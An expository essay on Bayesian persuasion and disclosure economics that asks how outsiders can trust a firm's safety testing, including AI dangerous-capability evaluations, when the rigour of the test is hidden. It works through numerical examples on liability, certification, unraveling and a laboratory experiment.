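# Persuasion With Hidden Tests: When Outsiders Cannot See How Informative a Firm's Testing Was

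## How persuasion works when the test is public, and what can be hidden

Bayesian persuasion is the part of economic theory that studies how one party can sway another's decision when it can only choose what evidence comes to light. "Bayesian" describes the decision-maker, who weighs evidence by the rules of probability and knows that the evidence was chosen to sway the decision. A firm that tests its own product is the natural example. A drug company runs trials and wants approval. A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) checks a new model for dangerous abilities and wants governments and the public to accept its release. In the standard theory, the decision-maker can see which test the firm ran, but in practice outsiders often see little more than a reported pass. To work out what outsiders lose when the test is hidden, we first need the case where it is public, for which the theory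 is complete and the arithmetic is short.

### States, tests and beliefs

In this section, the firm is the party that tests and the regulator is the party that decides, even if that party is really a buyer or the general public. The theory's terms are sender and receiver. Neither side knows whether the product is safe or unsafe, which matters to the decision. Economists call this fact the state. The regulator's prior is the probability it gives to "safe" before seeing any evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards.

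A test, or experiment, is any procedure whose results occur with different probabilities depending on the state. Suppose half of all products are safe, and a test passes 80% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 products, 40 safe and 10 unsafe ones pass, so a pass raises the regulator's belief that a product is safe from 0.5 to 0.8. A fail lowers it to 0.2. The better a test separates safe products from unsafe ones, the more informative, or rigorous, it is. A perfect test moves the belief to 0 or 1, and a test that passes every product leaves it at 0.5.

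In the example, a pass and a fail are equally likely, so the posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 average to the prior, 0.5. Posteriors must average to the prior under every test, because a regulator who expected the evidence to raise its opinion on balance should have raised it already. So a firm can't choose a test that makes its product look better on average, but it can gain a lot by choosing how likely good and bad news are and how strong each is.

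### The best test for the firm

The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). The firm can choose any test of its product, from perfect to worthless. When it chooses, it knows no more about the product than the regulator does. The regulator sees which test the firm chose and the unaltered result, then approves or rejects the product.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that their model applies even if no test is perfect, because the state can be defined as whatever the most informative available test would show. The firm then chooses how much of that information its own test reveals.

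*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) uses a numerical example of a product launch. The product is safe with probability 1/2. The regulator gains 1 by approving a safe product, loses 3 by approving an unsafe one and gets 0 by rejecting. If it thinks the product is safe with probability p, its expected payoff from approval is p − 3(1 − p), which is zero at p = 3/4. So the regulator approves if p is at least 3/4. At exactly 3/4 it is indifferent, and in the model it then approves, but a firm that doubted this could make its test slightly more rigorous. The firm gets 1 from approval and 0 from rejection, whether or not the product is safe.

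With no test, the regulator's belief that a product is safe stays at 1/2, and it rejects. With a perfect test, it approves exactly the safe products, which are half of the total. The firm does better with a laxer test that passes every safe product and one third of the unsafe ones. Out of 600 products, 300 safe and 100 unsafe ones pass. The regulator's posterior after a pass is therefore exactly 3/4, and it approves all 400. The probability of approval is 2/3, up from 1/2 with the perfect test.

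The regulator knows that one in four approved products is unsafe and, given its payoffs, is still willing to approve, so it has not been fooled. The test can let a third of the unsafe products through without any randomness. For example, if a third of unsafe cars fail only in side collisions, a crash test that covers only head-on collisions will pass that third.

No test can win approval with probability above 2/3. The regulator approves only at posteriors of 3/4 or more, so if it approves with probability q, the average posterior is at least (3/4)q. That average must equal the prior of 1/2, so q can't exceed 2/3. A slightly laxer test, which passes half of the unsafe products, gives a posterior of only 2/3 after a pass, and the regulator rejects every product. The firm's gain therefore depends on the regulator knowing that the test passes one in three unsafe products rather than one in two.

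The regulator gains nothing from this test. It approves a safe product half the time, gaining 1, and an unsafe one a sixth of the time, losing 3, so its expected payoff is zero, the same as with no test. A perfect test would have given it 1/2. The regulator could recover some of that if it could commit in advance to a stricter standard. If it required a 9/10 probability that the product is safe, the firm's best public test would let through only one in nine unsafe products, and the regulator's expected payoff would rise to 1/3. But this works only if the regulator can see the test.

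Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best test in general by graphing the firm's payoff against the regulator's posterior. In the approval example, the payoff is 0 for posteriors below 3/4 and 1 from there on. A test splits the prior into several posteriors, and the firm's expected payoff is the average of the graph's heights at those posteriors, weighted by their probabilities. With two posteriors, this average lies on the line joining the two points, directly above the prior. The firm's highest possible expected payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of a string stretched tight over the graph. This string is called the concave envelope, or concave closure. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 at posterior 0 to 1 at posterior 3/4, so its height over that range is 4/3 times the prior, or 2/3 at a prior of 1/2.

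The picture also gives the test. The string touches the graph at 0 and 3/4, so the test should produce these posteriors, and to average 1/2 they must occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. *Any* set of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some test. The probability of a result in a given state is the posterior for that state times the overall probability of the result, divided by the prior for that state. As in the earlier test, a safe product passes with probability (3/4 × 2/3) ÷ 1/2 = 1, and an unsafe one with probability (1/4 × 2/3) ÷ 1/2 = 1/3.

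Some of this holds beyond the example. If the regulator would approve anyway, a firm that only wants approval has no reason to test, since evidence could only hurt it. If the regulator would reject, and would still reject if its opinion shifted slightly, some test helps the firm as long as there is news the firm would want to share. When the best test leads to the outcome the firm likes least, the regulator is certain that this outcome is right. In the example, a fail proves the product unsafe. When the result favors the firm, the regulator is typically just barely convinced. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's own illustration, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, yet the prosecutor's best investigation leads to convictions in 60% of cases.

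### What the word "commitment" covers

In this model, the firm gets its full-commitment payoff, which is 2/3 in the approval example. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating with the regulator would give the firm more.

"Commitment" here combines three assumptions, which Arieli and Stewart separate. The choice of test is public, so the regulator knows exactly how informative it was; the firm discloses every result; and the firm cannot forge or misreport a result. A firm might satisfy any of these without the others. For example, a company may publish its study protocol but withhold the findings, or submit a genuine laboratory certificate without mentioning the other laboratories it tried.

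All three hold, more or less, in some settings. A soft-drink maker who runs a taste test in the street hides nothing. Prosecutors in the United States must hand over material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*. The major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. Kamenica and Gentzkow give all of these as cases where their assumption is a fair approximation. In most of them, the commitment comes from a law, a registry or an audience rather than from the firm itself.

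Some of these assumptions matter more than others. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome is the same if the firm may withhold its result, as long as the regulator knows which test it ran and the firm can't forge the result. In the approval example, a firm that passes shows its result, so the regulator concludes that a firm that shows nothing has failed. This assumes that the test always yields a result the firm could have shown. Economists call the general process unraveling, in which the audience treats silence as the worst news, so everyone with better news discloses it. If the choice of test is also secret, the reasoning gets much harder, because the regulator no longer knows what results the firm might have seen and withheld. Arieli and Stewart nevertheless find conditions under which the firm can still reach its full-commitment payoff.

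### Cheap talk, hard evidence and signals

Without the ban on forgery, the firm has only cheap talk, meaning statements it could make just as easily whether or not they were true. "Our product is safe" is cheap talk if nobody can check it. In the approval example, cheap talk achieves nothing. If some phrase won approval, firms with unsafe products would use it as readily as firms with safe ones, so it would carry no information, and the regulator would be back at 1/2 and would reject. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, similarly note that a judge learns nothing useful from a prosecutor who mainly wants convictions and has no power to commit.

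Hard evidence is different because the firm can withhold it but can't forge it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) gives the rule for a firm that already knows the state: its message must contain the truth, but not necessarily the whole truth. The firm can always say "the product is safe or unsafe", but it can say "the product is safe" only when that is true. If the firm in the approval example knows the state and follows this rule, the result is unraveling: safe firms prove that they are safe, the regulator rejects the rest, and approval has probability 1/2.

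The same firm facing the same regulator gets 0 from cheap talk, 1/2 from hard evidence about a state it already knows, and 2/3 from a public test that it chose before knowing the state. The best test passes exactly one third of unsafe products. A firm that already knew its product was unsafe would instead choose a test that was certain to pass it, if it could. The regulator would expect this and stop believing a pass. The firm avoids this problem by choosing the test in public before anyone knows whether the product is safe.

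Two more terms describe situations between these cases. Signalling is visible, usually burdensome conduct that reveals what someone privately knows, because the burden depends on what they know. In Michael Spence's classic 1973 model of education, abler workers find a degree easier to get, so a degree is evidence of ability even if the courses taught nothing. A firm with private grounds for confidence in its product might likewise choose a severe test that a less confident firm would dread. The model above rules this out because its firm has no private information when it chooses a test. A hidden action, by contrast, is a choice that affects the outcome but that the other side never observes, such as how carefully an insured driver drives.

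### What a firm can keep from view

In AI, a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on these evaluations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result depends on both the model and elicitation, the work testers do to draw out the model's full ability. They may refine their prompts, give the model tools such as web search, build scaffolding (extra software that helps it carry out a task), fine-tune it (train it further), or let it try many times and keep the best attempt. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, stresses that identical models can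 perform very differently under different elicitation. It cites earlier work in which single techniques raised a model's scores to the level of significantly larger models. A model passes when testers fail to find a dangerous capability, so weak elicitation makes a pass more likely. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), acknowledges that any one-time elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in real use.

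In this setting and in older ones, a firm can keep four things from the regulator.

A firm can hide results by showing some and withholding others, which is called selective disclosure. Dai and colleagues mention two well-documented cases from the pharmaceutical industry. GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers, and Merck delayed the release of data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Late reporting also happens outside scandals. In a count they cite of 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to report results, about 41% met the one-year deadline. Sometimes a test produces a null result, which leaves the firm with nothing to show, and outsiders cannot tell this from a concealed failure.

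A firm can hide how many tests it ran. The number it can run depends on money, time and, in medicine, how many patients it can recruit, and the regulator may know none of these. One impressive result is weaker evidence if it is the best of ten. Public registration of one trial doesn't rule this out, because the firm may have run others that it never registered.

The design of the test can also be hidden. Testing is overt when outsiders observe its design and covert when they don't. For an AI model, the design includes the exact version tested, whether its safeguards were switched on, the questions and the marking scheme. McCaslin and colleagues note that rigid grading, such as rejecting correct answers given in alternative units, can lower the scores of a model with strong underlying abilities. In a test for dangerous abilities, this helps the firm by making its model look safer than it is.

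Effort is the hardest of the four to see, and it is a hidden action in the strict sense. Two teams can follow the same written protocol while one spends weeks improving its prompts and the other spends an afternoon. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model's average score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% once the testers add scaffolding, raise the resource limits and count the best of five attempts. An outsider shown only the lower score couldn't know about the higher one, and if the testers had stopped early, the firm wouldn't know either.

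Some of this secrecy is in good faith. A full account of how testers got dangerous answers out of a model could help others get the same answers, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a firm give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in its report. Without some such arrangement, a careless firm with few methods to protect can publish the same short report as a careful firm that is keeping its methods secret.

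## A reported pass when the test's rigour is hidden

A clean safety report is more reassuring the harder the testers looked for danger. Suppose one in five new models is dangerous. A thorough test detects 90% of dangerous models, a weak test detects only 30%, and neither flags a harmless one. The firm must report truthfully whether it found anything, but the regulator can't see which test it ran. The regulator approves a model if the probability that it is dangerous is at most 10%.

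Out of 100 models, 80 are harmless and 20 are dangerous. If firms test them all thoroughly, 82 models get a clean report, and 2 of those are dangerous. A model with a clean report then has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator approves it. If firms use the weak test, 94 models get a clean report, and 14 of those are dangerous. The chance is then 14.9%, so the regulator refuses, even though the report may have the same wording as one from the thorough test.

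### Why the firm weakens its test

Approval is worth 10 to the firm. The thorough test costs it 1, and the weak one costs nothing. If the regulator could see which test the firm ran, the firm would choose the thorough one, win approval 82% of the time and earn 8.2 − 1 = 7.2 on average, while the weak test would earn it nothing.

Now suppose the test is hidden, and the regulator trusts the firm and approves every model with a clean report. A firm that secretly switches to the weak test wins approval 94% of the time and earns 9.4, which is 2.2 more than before. It saves 1 by skipping the thorough test and gains another 1.2 because an extra 12% of its models, all of them dangerous, win approval.

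An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for the firm and one for the regulator, in which neither side could do better by changing its own plan and the regulator is right about what the firm is doing. No equilibrium here includes thorough testing. If the regulator approves all clean reports, the firm prefers the weak test. If the regulator approves a random half of them, the firm's gain from weakening the test falls to 1.6. However few it approves, the gain never falls below 1, because the weak test is always cheaper. So the firm runs the weak test, and the regulator expects this and refuses every model.

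Both sides lose, because the regulator rejects models it would gladly have approved after a thorough test, and the firm earns 0 instead of 7.2. A firm that meant to test thoroughly would pay almost 7.2 for a way to prove it. Paying for the firm's testing wouldn't solve the problem, because even if the thorough test were free, the weak one would still earn the firm 1.2 more.

Some real developers, unlike this one, may test thoroughly whatever their incentives, out of conscience or because they want to know the answer. If the regulator believes that at least 43% of firms are like this, the average danger behind a clean report is no more than 10%, and it can approve every firm with a clean report. The careless firms then exploit the trust that the careful firms create, earning 9.4 each while the careful firms earn 7.2.

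### Making the firm pay for harm

Liability can lead the firm to test thoroughly even when outsiders cannot see which test it used. Suppose the firm must pay an amount L whenever an approved model turns out to be dangerous. The thorough test lets a dangerous model through 2% of the time, so the firm expects to earn 7.2 − 0.02L. The weak test does so 14% of the time, so the firm expects 9.4 − 0.14L. Thorough testing earns more only if L is above about 18.3. At L = 15, the firm expects 6.9 from the thorough test and 7.3 from the weak one. At L = 20, it expects 6.8 from the thorough test and 6.6 from the weak one.

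The threshold is nearly twice the value of approval. Of the payment, 10 cancels what the firm earns from getting a dangerous model approved, and the rest covers the cost of the thorough test. The firm pays 1 for every test, but the test changes the outcome for only 12% of models, so the cost per changed outcome is about 8.3.

These figures assume that harm is always discovered and that the firm always pays. If a court could trace only half of the harm to the firm, L would have to exceed about 36.7. A firm with no assets beyond the product might be unable to pay even 18.3, and once a penalty is large enough to bankrupt the firm, increasing it has no further effect. Random audits can avoid some of these problems by penalizing the weak test itself, whether or not harm follows.

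A large enough L makes it reasonable for the regulator to trust a reported pass, but it doesn't guarantee thorough testing. If the firm expects the regulator to refuse everything, it has no reason to test thoroughly, because it faces no liability and can't win approval. It therefore saves money by running the weak test, and the regulator is right to refuse.

### When the firm can prove part of what it found

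In the effort example, the regulator had only the firm's word that the test was any good. Outsiders often have more evidence, such as a laboratory certificate or an auditor's opinion. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives a general account of what such evidence can do when the test is hidden.

In this model, a product is either good or bad, and the firm and regulator start with the same prior. The firm secretly chooses any test, at no cost, and sees the result, which gives it a private posterior. Rules then determine which messages the firm can send at each posterior. At one extreme, cheap talk, it can make any claim regardless of what it found. At the other, it must report its posterior exactly. In between, a certifier might confirm only that the probability of a good product is at least one half, or assign one of a few grades. The regulator knows these rules but sees only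 the message. The firm never prefers the regulator to think worse of the product.

Escudé assumes that what the firm can prove depends only on its conclusion about the product, not on how it reached that conclusion. A firm that reached a posterior of 0.8 through a long investigation can get the same certificates as one that reached 0.8 through a lucky shortcut.

The main results depend on whether the firm can "prove news better than the prior". It can if some message would leave it better off than having no evidence, even when the regulator reads that message as sceptically as the rules allow. The most sceptical reading of a certificate of "at least one half" is a probability of exactly one half, so the firm meets the condition if the regulator would act more favourably at one half than at its prior. The firm never meets it with cheap talk, because a firm with the worst findings could send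 any message.

Escudé proves that if the firm meets this condition, in every equilibrium it learns only just enough to support each message it sends. If it shows a certificate of "at least one half", its posterior is exactly one half. The regulator expects this and assumes the lowest posterior consistent with each message, so it ends up with the same belief as the firm. This is unraveling again, except that the regulator is now sceptical of favourable certificates as well as of silence.

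To see why, suppose the firm used a test demanding enough that its posterior was 0.8 whenever it earned a certificate of "at least one half". The regulator would come to read the certificate as 0.8. The firm could then secretly relax the test so that a good result gave a posterior of 0.7. It would still earn the certificate, and the regulator, seeing no change, would still read it as 0.8. But good results would be more common, because posteriors must average to the prior, so a weaker good result can occur more often. The firm has the same incentive to relax the test at 0.7 and at 0.6. The incentive disappears only at one half, where the firm would lose its certificate if it weakened the test any further.

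If the firm can't prove news more favourable than the prior, it can never gain from secret testing. Escudé shows that the firm's best equilibrium is then one in which it learns nothing and the regulator acts on the prior.

The argument works only if the product has just two possible states and the firm always prefers outsiders to think more highly of it. With more states, a weaker result behind one certificate could make another favourable message less likely, so the firm might not gain by weakening its test. The model also leaves out the cost of testing, which gave the firm a second reason to test less rigorously in the effort example.

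### A worked example with three decisions

Escudé (2024), in an earlier version of *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, works through a case in which the regulator has three options, which we can think of as rejection, a limited release and a full release. These are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the firm. The prior probability that the product is good is 1/3. The regulator allows a limited release once the posterior probability reaches 2/5 and a full release once it reaches 4/5.

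If the test were public, the firm would choose one that produced a posterior of either 0 or 4/5. These must average 1/3, so 4/5 occurs with probability 5/12, and the firm's expected payoff would be 3 × 5/12 = 1.25.

Now suppose the test is hidden, and the firm can either stay silent or show a certificate that the probability is at least 1/2. If the regulator took the certificate to mean a probability of 4/5, the firm could secretly switch to a test that yields a probability of either 0 or 1/2. This would raise its chance of earning the certificate from 5/12 to 2/3 and its expected payoff from 1.25 to 2. The regulator therefore takes the certificate to mean 1/2 and allows only a limited release. In the only equilibrium, the firm uses the test that yields 0 or 1/2, and its expected payoff is 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. Hiding the test thus lowers the firm's expected payoff by nearly half, although the firm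 never deceives the regulator.

We can get the same answer with the stretched string from the public case if we change what the graph shows. At each posterior, we now plot the firm's payoff from its best available certificate under the most sceptical reading. The graph is at 0 below a posterior of 1/2 and at 1 from there on, because even a firm that is certain its product is good can prove only "at least 1/2". A string stretched over this graph has a height of 2/3 at the prior of 1/3.

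A more demanding certificate would help this firm. If it could also prove a probability of at least 9/10, it would aim for that instead. It would succeed with probability 10/27 and win a full release each time, so its expected payoff would be about 1.11. Escudé proves that a firm that can already prove news better than the prior never loses from an additional certificate. Such a firm also doesn't lose if a certifier splits its existing grades into finer ones.

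But gaining the ability to prove such news may hurt a firm. In another of Escudé's examples, the thresholds stay the same, but the prior is 1/2 and a limited release is worth 2. With cheap talk, the firm can say that it doesn't know whether the product is good. The regulator's belief stays at 1/2, so it allows a limited release and the firm gets 2. If a certificate for 9/10 becomes available, a firm without one can no longer credibly claim not to know, because the regulator assumes that it looked for the evidence and failed to find it. The firm now has to seek the certificate, which it earns with probability 5/9, and its expected payoff falls to 5/3.

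### Which certificates help the firm, and which help the regulator

In the approval example, half of all products are safe, and the regulator approves a product if the probability that it is safe is at least 3/4. The best public test gave the firm a payoff of 2/3. If the firm hides the test and only claims a pass, the claim is cheap talk and the firm's payoff is 0.

A certificate that the product is safe with probability at least 0.6 doesn't help the firm win approval. If the regulator approved because of it, the firm would secretly use a test that passed two thirds of the unsafe products, which is just rigorous enough to earn the certificate. The regulator would then be wrong to approve, because it needs the probability of safety to be at least 3/4. The firm could run a much better test, but this certificate couldn't prove that it had.

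If the certificate instead requires a probability of at least 3/4, the firm gets its full-commitment payoff of 2/3. The regulator no longer needs to see the test, because the firm would lose its certificate if it secretly weakened the test at all. The table shows what happens as the required probability rises, when the firm can either show one certificate or stay silent.

| Certified probability that the product is safe | Unsafe products that pass | Firm's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
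|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | No approvals | 0 | 0 |
| At least 0.6 | No approvals | 0 | 0 |
| At least 3/4 | 1 in 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| At least 9/10 | 1 in 9 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Certainty | None | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A certificate set at 9/10 gives the regulator a payoff of 1/3, the same as it could get with a public test by committing to that standard, but now it doesn't have to commit to anything or see the test. This works only if the firm can't get a lower certificate. If certificates for both 3/4 and 9/10 were available, the firm would aim for 3/4, the regulator would still approve, and the regulator's payoff would fall back to 0.

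The best arrangement for the regulator is therefore to certify only conclusive proof. The firm can then win approval only by finding out for certain that its product is safe, so it chooses a perfect test and the regulator learns the truth. Escudé proves that an arrangement guarantees full learning, whatever the prior and the firm's payoffs, only if even a firm with the worst possible findings can send every message short of conclusive good news. The guarantee doesn't cover a firm that would already get its best outcome at the prior, since it has no reason to test.

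Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Disclosure of endogenous information*, studied a certifier that can confirm any posterior exactly, so the firm can always prove precisely what it found but may choose not to. As Escudé reports their result, the firm reveals everything it learned and gets its full-commitment payoff, as if its test had been public. In the approval example, the firm chooses a test that passes one third of the unsafe products. The regulator then knows everything the firm knows, but its payoff is 0 because the firm chose not to learn more.

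All of this depends on someone being able to certify a probability. Escudé argues that in many settings outsiders can check a finding more easily than the process behind it, and gives auditors, fact-checkers and accreditation bodies as examples of who might do so. This is plausible when the evidence is convincing by itself. But in the effort example, a clean result means a 2.4% chance of danger after one test and 14.9% after the other, so a certifier who saw only the result couldn't tell which figure to confirm. It would also need to know how hard the testers had looked, which the regulator can't see.

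When a test searches for a danger, the firm can easily prove the bad news it would rather withhold, but it needs a witness to its methods to prove the good news. If a model gives a working recipe for a weapon, anyone qualified can check the recipe, however the testers obtained it. If the testers find nothing, they have nothing comparable to show. With a witness, a certificate that the probability of danger is at most 10% would be enough to restore thorough testing and the firm's 7.2 in the effort example, because the firm could get the certificate only by running the thorough test.

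### What people did in the laboratory

These results assume that both sides reason perfectly about what the other might be hiding. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how closely people approach this. They recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University for 24 sessions and assigned each to be a sender or receiver. In each of 25 paid rounds, participants had new partners and a computer drew a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly. The sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red, whatever the ball's colour. A rational receiver should therefore guess red only if the probability of red is at least one half.

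The sender first chose a public plan, which set how often each colour of ball would lead to the message "red", the message "blue" or no message. Then the sender saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. The message followed the original plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session, and the receiver knew this probability. In half of the sessions, senders could send any message. In the others, messages were verifiable, so a sender had to either name the true colour or say nothing.

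To measure how much information senders gave, Fréchette and colleagues used the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would have made. This correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they always reveal the colour. The averages below come from the last ten rounds, when the students had already had time to learn the game.

| Chance that the public plan applies | Verifiable messages: predicted | Verifiable: observed | Unverifiable messages: predicted | Unverifiable: observed |
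|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

When senders could lie and would probably get to revise their public plan, their messages were useless, as the theory predicts. When they couldn't lie but were just as likely to get to revise the plan, their messages were nearly as informative as possible, so hard evidence almost fully made up for the lack of commitment.

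As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. A sender who can commit but can't lie does best to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, which is like choosing a test no more rigorous than it needs to be. If the sender is silent, the ball is then red with probability one half, which is just enough for a guess of red.

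In the sessions where the public plan had an 80% chance of applying, senders who could lie announced plans with an informativeness of 0.43, but their secret revisions had an informativeness of only 0.02. Receivers seem to have understood this risk. They responded strongly to a plan's informativeness when the plan was fully binding, and largely ignored it when the plan had only a 20% chance of applying.

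The last row of the table fits the theory worst. With full commitment, the two kinds of message should carry the same amount of information, but the figures were 0.77 and 0.34. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders acted as though their public plan didn't bind them. For example, in early results they presented in 2017 for verifiable messages, senders' plans revealed 95% of red balls and hid 80% of blue ones in about a third of the data. Such a plan is sensible for someone who has already seen the ball, but it gives up the chance to make silence persuasive.

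When senders could lie, the same blindness made them overclaim. The 2017 figures imply that, across all senders with full commitment, the ball was red only about 46% of the time when the message was "red", just short of the 50% a rational receiver needs to guess red. A firm that made this mistake would publish a test too lax for a pass to persuade a rational receiver. Real receivers became gradually more willing to guess red as the evidence improved, rather than switching from blue at exactly 50%. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that a sender facing them would have earned most with a plan somewhat more informative than the theoretical optimum.

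The experiment isn't a direct test of hidden rigour. Its senders could change what they reported after seeing the ball, whereas the firm in the effort example reports truthfully but secretly chooses how hard to look. The senders also got their information without effort or expense, and the researchers told receivers the exact chance that the public plan would apply, which regulators rarely know.

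Fréchette and colleagues also ran a version in which a rational receiver needed a probability of 3/4 before guessing red, the same standard as in the approval example. With full commitment, informativeness should have risen from 0.50 to 0.79. In the 2017 results it rose only from 0.34 to 0.45. Measured by receivers' actual guesses, informativeness didn't rise. The correlation was 0.21 under the ordinary standard and 0.20 under the stricter one.

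## What silence means when a test may have produced no result

So far the firm has had a report or a certificate to show. Often it shows nothing, and outsiders must interpret its silence. They can infer that the result was bad only if they are sure the firm had a result.

Suppose every product has a grade from 1 to 5, and each grade is equally common. Buyers, who take the regulator's place in most of this section, pay the average grade they expect. A firm knows its own grade and can either prove it or stay silent, but it can't forge a better one. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 3, so firms with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove their grade. The silent firms would then have grades of 1, 2 or 3, and buyers would pay them only 2. Firms with a 3 would then prove their grade too, which would lower the price for silent firms to 1.5, and firms with a 2 would follow. Only firms with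 a 1 would have no reason to prove their grade, so buyers end up paying silent firms 1.

This is the full argument for unraveling, which economists credit to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and to Paul Milgrom, who published a version the same year. If the argument always held, governments would rarely need to force firms to disclose; they would only have to make proof cheap and punish forgery. But it also assumes that buyers follow this reasoning and know every firm has a grade to prove.

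### When the firm may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as forecasts of annual earnings, which would move the share price without changing the earnings. In Dye's model, a manager may have no information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that managers disclose only part of what they know because investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or knows something bad.

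Suppose 50 out of 100 firms with graded products have no proof of their grade, perhaps because the laboratory didn't finish in time, and their average grade is 3. The other 50 can prove their grades and include 10 firms with each grade. If those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, there are 70 silent firms with an average grade of 2.57. A firm that can prove a 3 does better by proving it, and a firm with a 2 does better by staying silent, so the unraveling stops there.

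The average price across all 100 firms is still 3, so firms as a group gain nothing by hiding bad grades. But a firm that hides a 1 gets 1.57 more than its product is worth. That gain comes at the expense of the 50 firms with no grade, which get 0.43 less on average than their products are worth because they cannot prove that they have no grade to hide.

Firms gain less by hiding a low grade when null results are rarer. If only 10% of firms had no proof, buyers would pay a silent firm 1.71, so only firms with a grade of 1 would hide it. Later events can also reveal that a firm hid its grade, as Jung and Kwon point out. If bad news about the whole industry pushed the price paid to silent firms below 2, firms hiding a 2 would prove it, and buyers would learn that those firms had already known their grade.

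### When the firm also chooses the test

Dye's managers have no control over what evidence they receive. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a firm that chooses its own test. The firm starts out knowing no more about its product than buyers do. It secretly picks one of several tests, each of which may produce no result. If it gets a result, it can show it or pretend that there was none. Buyers learn which test the firm ran only if it shows a result. They then pay what they expect the product to be worth.

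Suppose quality is either 0 or 1, with equal odds. The firm can choose between two tests that never make a mistake but sometimes give no result, one of them 20% of the time and the other 50%. Out of 100 products, the more reliable test identifies 40 good ones, which the firm reveals, and 40 bad ones, which it hides. It gives no result for the other 20, half of which are good. The firm is therefore silent about 60 products, of which 10 are good, so their average value is 1/6. With the less reliable test, the firm reveals 25 good products, hides 25 bad ones and gets no result for 50. It is silent about 75 products, of which 25 are good, so their average value is 1/3. If buyers know which test the firm uses, its average price is 0.5 with either test.

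Suppose buyers expect the less reliable test and pay 1/3 for a product when the firm is silent. If the firm secretly switches to the more reliable test, it sells 40% of products at a price of 1 and the remaining 60% at 1/3, for an average of 0.6. The firm doesn't gain from the reverse switch. If buyers expect the more reliable test, they pay only 1/6 when the firm is silent, and a firm that uses the less reliable test gets an average of 0.375. So in the only equilibrium, the firm uses the more reliable test, and buyers pay less when it is silent than they would if they expected the other test.

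DeMarzo and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of tests, and call it the minimum principle. In equilibrium, the firm chooses the test and the rule for hiding results that together lead outsiders to assign the lowest value to silence.

The proof compares what buyers believe with what the firm does. Let V be the average quality of all products. For a test A and a given rule about what to hide, let s(A) be the average quality of a silent product. If buyers know the test and the rule, they price every product correctly on average, so the firm's average price is V. Now suppose buyers expect A, but the firm secretly uses B. Whenever it shows a result, it gets the same price as if buyers had expected B all along, because the result reveals the test. Whenever it stays silent, it gets s(A) instead of s(B). Its average price is therefore

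V + (probability of silence under B) × (s(A) − s(B)).

In the example, this is 0.5 + 0.6 × (1/3 − 1/6) = 0.6. Every test in the model sometimes gives a null result, so the probability of silence is never zero, and the switch raises the average price whenever s(B) is lower than s(A). A test can't be the equilibrium choice if another has a lower silence value. If s(A) is already the lowest possible, no switch can raise the average price above V. Choosing at random between tests doesn't help either, because the value of silence would then be an average over those tests, and the firm would do better by always using the one with the lowest silence value.

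Unraveling is the special case of this result in which firms always have something to show, so buyers take silence to mean the worst possible grade. When a firm may have nothing to show, buyers still interpret its silence in the worst way that the firm's options allow.

In the effort example, secrecy led the firm to run a weaker test because a clean report looked the same whether the test was weak or strong. Here the result comes with a truthful description of the test, so the firm can't pass off a weak test's result as a strong one's, and secrecy leads it to run a better test. The minimum principle doesn't apply to a report that leaves out how hard the testers looked.

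### How much a firm hides, and what it will pay to test

DeMarzo and colleagues work through a case with a less accurate test. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the test gives a score equal to its quality, 0 or 1, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the gap between good and bad. The test gives no result 2% of the time. In equilibrium, buyers think a silent firm's product has a 19.4% chance of being good. The firm hides any score that implies a lower chance and reveals all others. It would reveal a score that implied a 30% chance, even though buyers started at 50%, because silence would lower their estimate to 19.4%.

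These figures imply that about 12% of firms stay silent. Only one in six of those had no result, and the rest are hiding a bad score. The 2% of firms with no result are therefore enough to let another 10% pass off a bad score as no result.

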